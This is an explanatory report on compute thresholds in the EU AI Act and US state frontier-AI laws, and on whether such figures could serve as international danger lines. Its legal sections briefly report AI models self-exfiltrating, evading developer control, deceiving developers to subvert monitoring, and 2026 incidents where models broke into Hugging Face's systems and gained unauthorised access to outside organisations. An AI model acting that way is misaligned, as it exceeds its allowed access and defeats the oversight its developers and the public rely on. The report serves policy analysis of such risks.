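# Compute and capability thresholds in law as national danger lines for AI

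## What is a legal AI threshold, and what would make it a danger line?

A legal AI threshold is a value, written into law, at which special duties begin for the developer of an AI model. Most such laws define it as an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models, its term for the largest general-purpose models, sets it at 10^26. Developers of models above the threshold typically must, for example, assess risks and report serious incidents.

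Lawmakers use these figures to decide whom to supervise. But a statute is also a public act of a state that other states can read, so the same figure might serve as a danger line. A danger line is the point at which a state believes that further AI development risks catastrophe or loss of control. Loss of control means that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. If rival powers knew each other's danger lines, they might find it easier to hold back together. Whether a compute threshold could serve as a danger line depends partly on what it measures.

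### Counting operations

These models are neural networks, which consist mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer combines the parameters with an input, such as a passage of text, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. During training, the computer compares each guess with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as an addition or multiplication.

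Unlike FLOP, FLOPS with a capital S measures the speed of hardware, in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites regulatory proposals that use each unit, for example 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster that actually sustained 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

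Nobody tallies the operations one by one. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the standard approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (Researchers often write N for the parameters and call it the 6ND estimate.) The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. Producing the guess takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens (16.7 trillion), the sum is

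6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

which puts the model right at the European line. The approximation suits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, P has to be the number in use.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. One European Commission example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes it runs at half that. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or ten thousand chips running for a little over three weeks. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

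Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase in a few years. These figures exclude inference compute, the operations a model uses when people run it after training.

### What the line measures, and what happens there

Compute is an input that matters to lawmakers only as a sign of what a model can do. Belfield grants that it would be more direct to tie scrutiny to capabilities themselves. But developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. They can estimate compute from their plans before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the same advantage and adds that companies that run or monitor data centres may be able to check the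 figure from outside.

A capability threshold is triggered by what a model can do, as shown by tests or expert judgement. The trigger might be the ability to carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, or to do AI research with no human help. So far, mainly companies have adopted such thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the capability thresholds in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with regulators' use of compute as a proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a threshold set on risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is the closest of the three to what a frightened government cares about, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

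Thresholds also differ in what happens when a developer crosses them. A coverage threshold determines which models or developers a law applies to. A developer that crosses it takes on duties but may continue. At a stopping threshold, development or release must halt or needs permission. The European and Californian numbers are coverage thresholds, whereas stopping thresholds based on compute are found in proposals such as the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues. It would use licences, controls on chip production and limits built into chips to make training runs above a set size practically impossible. A stopping threshold can also be based on capability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) until the public strongly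 supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

A reporting threshold can grow into a danger line. In the route Belfield sketches, companies first notify the government before a very large training run. Later they have to submit a risk assessment with the notice, perhaps a structured safety argument like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually the regulator has to approve the run, which cannot go ahead unless the company demonstrates that it is safe. The threshold could stay at the same number of operations throughout while its meaning changed completely. An outsider who knows only that a country has set a threshold at 10^26 operations therefore can't tell whether the country considers runs of that size dangerous.

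### Restraint through fear of losing control

Rival states usually restrain each other by threatening harm. Advanced AI may give them another reason for restraint, because a system that escapes its makers' control could ruin everyone, including the country that built it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence partly on this fear in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the rivals suffer along with it. Either way, they have reason to stop the project, and they could do so by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects such sabotage has less to gain from trying. The paper calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction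 of the nuclear age. But Hendrycks and Khoja stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on disrupting a project before it is finished. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes that the threat is strong enough, since sabotage would probably delay a determined state without stopping it.

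Fear of losing control might hold states back even if nobody threatened sabotage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models this as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first country to build artificial general intelligence, which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) but lose c.

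Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would be better off going slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 3, mutual caution gives each country 6, and a country that breaks away gets only 5. Caution can then last, but it is not guaranteed, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too.

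Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same gains and risks, and this assumption matters a great deal. If the numbers above stay the same but one country believes that c is 3 while the other believes it is 1, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried country can predict this. Since it will bear the cost anyway, it gets 3 by racing and 1 by staying cautious, so it races too, even though it considers the likely result a disaster.

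The details depend on the model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. C is the harm from that catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Applying their formulas to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, gives two critical values of C. A state that believes C is above about 0.8 will pause if its rival also pauses, and a state that believes C is above about 2.2 will pause even if its rival races. If one state believes C is 3 and the other believes it is 0.5, the first pauses, the second races, and the second wins about two times in three. Roussel and colleagues find a similar lopsided outcome, which they call "Subversion", when a leading state pauses and a lagging one races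 because it has a chance to overtake. They leave differing beliefs about C to future work.

Neither game includes a scale of AI capability, but one could be added. The harm a state expects presumably grows as AI systems become more powerful, and its danger line is roughly the capability level at which that harm exceeds the gain from coming first. If two states' lines are far apart, then at capability levels between those lines, one state wants everybody to stop while the other sees ordinary technical progress, so no shared fear restrains the second state. If states can sabotage each other's projects, the gap is also dangerous, because the worried state may attack a project that its rival considers harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states without a clear view of each other's progress would tend to escalate early or by mistake. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that mutual restraint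 is both preferable and achievable, treats a shared understanding of the dangers as something states still have to establish.

A published legal number seems useful for drawing a danger line because it is official, public and much more definite than a speech about existential risk. Training at this scale is also hard to hide, since it needs large buildings full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. MIRI wants deterrence to rely on earlier lines that are easier to monitor, and suggests basing one on the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that lines need to be so precise.

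### Three tests

To work as a danger line between rivals, a threshold must be clear to a rival, stay fixed, and track danger.

A danger line is legible if a rival can tell both where it is and whether someone has crossed it. Publishing a statute reveals the number but not what the state means by it. Crossings are harder to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on compute figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list unclear red lines and limited visibility among the reasons deterrence works less well for AI than for nuclear weapons.

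A threshold can stay fixed in its number or in the level of capability it marks, and these two aims conflict. Legislators or officials can change the number. But even if they leave it alone, the capability it corresponds to rises as algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) improves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that efficiency doubles every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and will fall below a threshold that used to catch it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limit. That keeps the line at about the same level of capability, but rivals have to keep relearning the figure.

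A legal AI threshold is a danger line if the models above it are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. *The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for a training limit meant to restrain dangerous AI: training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model developers can train below the limit must remain harmless. A threshold set too high fails the second condition because developers can train dangerous models below it. One set too low catches many harmless models, and a rival who sees them cross it without incident learns to ignore it.

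It may be difficult to do well on all of these at once. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said of red lines for AI that improves itself, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A count of operations is about as concrete as a red line can get. "Loss of control" names the danger, but two governments could argue for years about whether it had begun.

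## What happens when a model crosses the EU's threshold?

A model that crosses the EU's coverage threshold of 10^25 FLOP enters a legal category with extra duties. Some consequences follow from crossing the threshold alone, but others, including any measure that could take the model off the market, need a separate decision by the European Commission. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

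| Consequence | What brings it about |
| --- | --- |
| The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" | The number alone |
| The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks | The number alone |
| The developer must assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The number alone |
| A model above the number leaves the category | The Commission accepts the developer's arguments |
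| A model below the number enters the category | The Commission designates it |
| The developer faces an evaluation, a sales restriction, a recall or a fine | The Commission decides case by case |

### From a number to a presumption

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

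The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale risks that the most capable general-purpose models pose to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes among these risks loss of control over the model, which is the risk that motivates danger lines. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities unless the developer can show otherwise.

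Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission states that this level is not fixed. A model at the frontier today may therefore stop being high-impact once its rivals overtake it, even though it could do as much harm as before.

Article 51(3) treats the number in the same way. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change parts of an EU law within powers that the law gives it. The number therefore follows the frontier of AI development, whereas a state drawing a danger line would want it to follow danger.

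### Notification and duties

A company that places a model on the market, which the Act calls the model's provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

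A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting the model's compute, even after release. If it releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates, so a model that its provider honestly puts at 8 × 10^24 could actually have taken 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

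The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the additional duties, which come from Article 55, in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. A provider has to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

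The Act excuses providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, but they lose that exemption if their model has systemic risk. Any provider can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has its own risk tiers.

The European Commission interprets the duty to assess risk as beginning with the main training run and continuing for as long as the model is in use. Serious incidents include the "self-exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which the model copies itself out of its developer's systems. That would be a fairly clear sign that the developer had lost control of the model. The resulting duty under Article 55 is to document and report the incident.

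These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

### Leaving the category, or entering it from below

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission wants benchmark results or forecasts, and details of the design and training data. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

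A provider cannot avoid the duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The duties continue while the Commission considers a provider's objection. If the Commission agrees with the objection, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

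The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of experts that advises it. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute and the number of registered users. The number of users has little to do with what a model can do, so a moderately capable model might qualify because many people use it. In 2025 the firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like the Chinese company DeepSeek's, whether or not it met the compute threshold.

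After such a designation, duties start when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if the provider failed to report it. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined.

A model below the compute threshold is still legally in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, even without a decision. But the Act leaves the tests for such capabilities to later delegated acts, and the European Commission said in 2025 that until it adopted one, providers would have to notify the Commission only if their models met the compute criteria. A dangerous model trained with little compute could therefore go unreported until the Commission noticed it.

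Outsiders would learn about these classifications mainly from a public list. Article 52(6), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Notifications go through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In April 2026, that guidelines page named no designated model, but it is a guide to the rules and not the required list, so this doesn't show that the Commission had designated none.

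### What goes into the count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. The European Commission generally wants providers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If they merge several models into one, they add up the compute of all of them. Low-precision arithmetic counts the same as high-precision arithmetic, even though it takes fewer computing resources.

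The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produces, also counts toward the total unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

When counting compute toward the threshold, providers may leave out safety tests, other evaluations, and experiments whose only lasting product is what the researchers learned. A laboratory could use 10^26 FLOP to find a more efficient training method and then 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with it, and only the compute for training that model would count.

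Another exclusion concerns distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". The parent's own training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Suppose that a company trained a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the parent uses 10^11 parameters for each token. The company has it write 10^13 tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter and token:

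2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

It then trains a model with 2 × 10^10 parameters on this text, at six operations per parameter and token:

6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The small model may have learned much of what the parent can do, but its total is 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate it.

### When someone else modifies the model

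The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must send its own notification and take on the full set of duties.

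The threshold for modifications rises with the original model's training compute. It is 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25, and 2 × 10^26 for one trained with 6 × 10^26. The second figure is twenty times the amount at which a new model comes under the stricter rules. The Commission justifies the relative test by noting that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore tighten the rules for everyone who builds on its model.

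The Commission acknowledged that few modifications reached these levels in 2025. A small modification can also be dangerous, since fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards might take a tiny fraction of the original compute and fall far below the indicative line.

### Models that stay inside the company

The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act with lawmakers' July 2026 changes. An American or Chinese company that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and kept it out of Europe would therefore seem to have no duties to the EU, not even notification. The Act has a separate exclusion for national security.

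Using a model only in-house does not always avoid the rules. The European Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A company that ran its customer service on an unreleased model could therefore be covered. If a company trains a model intending to release it, the Commission also expects the company to report the training run well before any release.

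A company may also train a model for its own research, with no intention of selling it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the website SAIG, recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble also excludes, in principle, purely internal uses that don't affect third parties or people's rights.

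This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still come under the Act. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that there is a structural gap, because the Act's duties start when a model is placed on the market and these models were still in testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

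The law is unsettled here, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. One could argue that a research model that writes much of the code for a commercial successor is essential to providing a product, but that argument is a weak basis for a danger line. Andrš points out that AI systems that build their own successors would often operate inside the companies that made them, where the Act's coverage is least certain.

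### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model even before its release, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

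The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how such an evaluation works. The Commission can require access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot track the tests. It can also appoint independent experts, after considering their ties to the provider over at least the previous year, so inspections need not depend on the AI Office's own staff.

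Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. It can act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. For this, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence suggesting at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

This power comes closest to a stopping threshold, but no amount of compute triggers it. The Commission needs an infringement to use it, and training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is not an infringement. The power also covers providers of general-purpose models below the threshold. A ban on sales in Europe would not in itself prevent a company from training the model or using it elsewhere.

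The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this first use of the new powers but did not name the companies. The Office asked providers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026) by the software company Unless. More than thirty companies that had published no summary of their training data received separate questions about copyright.

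The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026) says the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The models' behaviour prompted the requests, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents at all.

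## What do American state laws trigger, and for whom?

Unlike the EU, American states do not presume that a model above their compute threshold is among the most capable. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some documents, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. More demanding duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same design, but their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 California's is the only one of the three in force.

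### Who counts as a frontier developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, similar to what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The definition includes integer operations because chips can do some of this arithmetic with whole numbers.

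The threshold is ten times the European one. A developer would reach it by training, for example, a model of about 316 billion parameters on 53 trillion tokens.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. SB 53's counting rule is one sentence long, and developers in California have to work out from it how to treat synthetic data, failed experiments and distillation. The European Commission's guidelines cover all three.

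A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, even if it never finishes the run or releases the model. Duties under the EU's law, by contrast, depend on placing a model on the market. The definition refers to the compute that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, although the text could be clearer.

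A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big corporation counts as large from the start. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford a compliance department, but it poorly predicts who can build a dangerous model. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but almost no sales could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and still avoid the stricter duties. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

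### What each group has to do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model;
- report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it;
- tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
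- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- respect the Act's whistleblower protections.

A smaller developer's transparency report must give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

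Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests whether its models reach them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

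SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide which companies must write down capability thresholds, but lets the companies choose those capability thresholds. Once a company has published its framework, breaking it violates California law, so a company that had committed to stop training at a certain capability would act illegally if it continued. But the Act does not require any such commitment, and a company can change one it has made, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

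*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasons for this arrangement. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

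Some of this evidence concerns models that the public never sees. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California therefore receives information about the systems that the EU's law is least certain to cover. But these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, once a year from January 2027. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

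The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. With reasonable cause, these employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. A frontier developer may not stop them or punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a monthly update on their complaint. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

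Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks the rules on publication, incident reports or false statements, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Employees can sue either kind of developer for retaliation.

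### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines the danger it is concerned with. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
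- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item brings loss of control into American law. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

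Reporting depends on the narrower term "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model, or theft or copying of its parameters, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's deception of its developer counts even without injury if the model is trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

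Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a model that copied itself to outside servers would be a serious incident even if it hurt nobody. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the company while doing so and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The same test would apply to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, unless it injured people or did damage on the scale given in the definition.

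SB 53 does not connect this definition of danger to the compute threshold, so a rival would be misreading the law if it took 10^26 FLOP as California's estimate of where catastrophe begins. The Act covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP even if every test shows it to be harmless, and leaves out one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that could help someone make a biological weapon. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

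### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue trained its largest model to date with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

If the company places the model on the EU market, it must notify the European Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. A breach could cost it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million.

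SB 53 places no duties on the same company. Its model is not a frontier model, so the company is not a frontier developer and cannot be a large frontier developer. Its revenue is twenty times California's minimum, but the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute test. The Act also encourages voluntary reports of incidents with smaller models, but only from frontier developers. California officials cannot bring the model under the Act by designating it as dangerous, as the Commission can with a model below 10^25.

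The company would become a large frontier developer if it trained the model with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. It would also become one if it started a separate run planned at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even before the new model existed. In that case, most of the Act still wouldn't apply to the older model, but the whistleblower rules would, because they cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be 0.01% of the company's annual revenue.

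### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended act closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

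New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) both repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the stricter duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
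| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Main additions for large developers | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement, yearly outside audit |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

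The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can also start earlier than California's 15-day deadline, which runs from the discovery of an incident. The 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation.

An office within New York's Department of Financial Services administers the state's law and can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. It has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and this is its main weakness compared with the other two laws.

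The only new idea in these later laws is Illinois's outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This will give outsiders better information than a company's own account. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

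### Do any of these laws forbid training?

None of the three state laws forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act does not forbid training above its own, lower threshold. Developers do not need a state official's approval to train or release a model. This report calls all of these numbers coverage thresholds.

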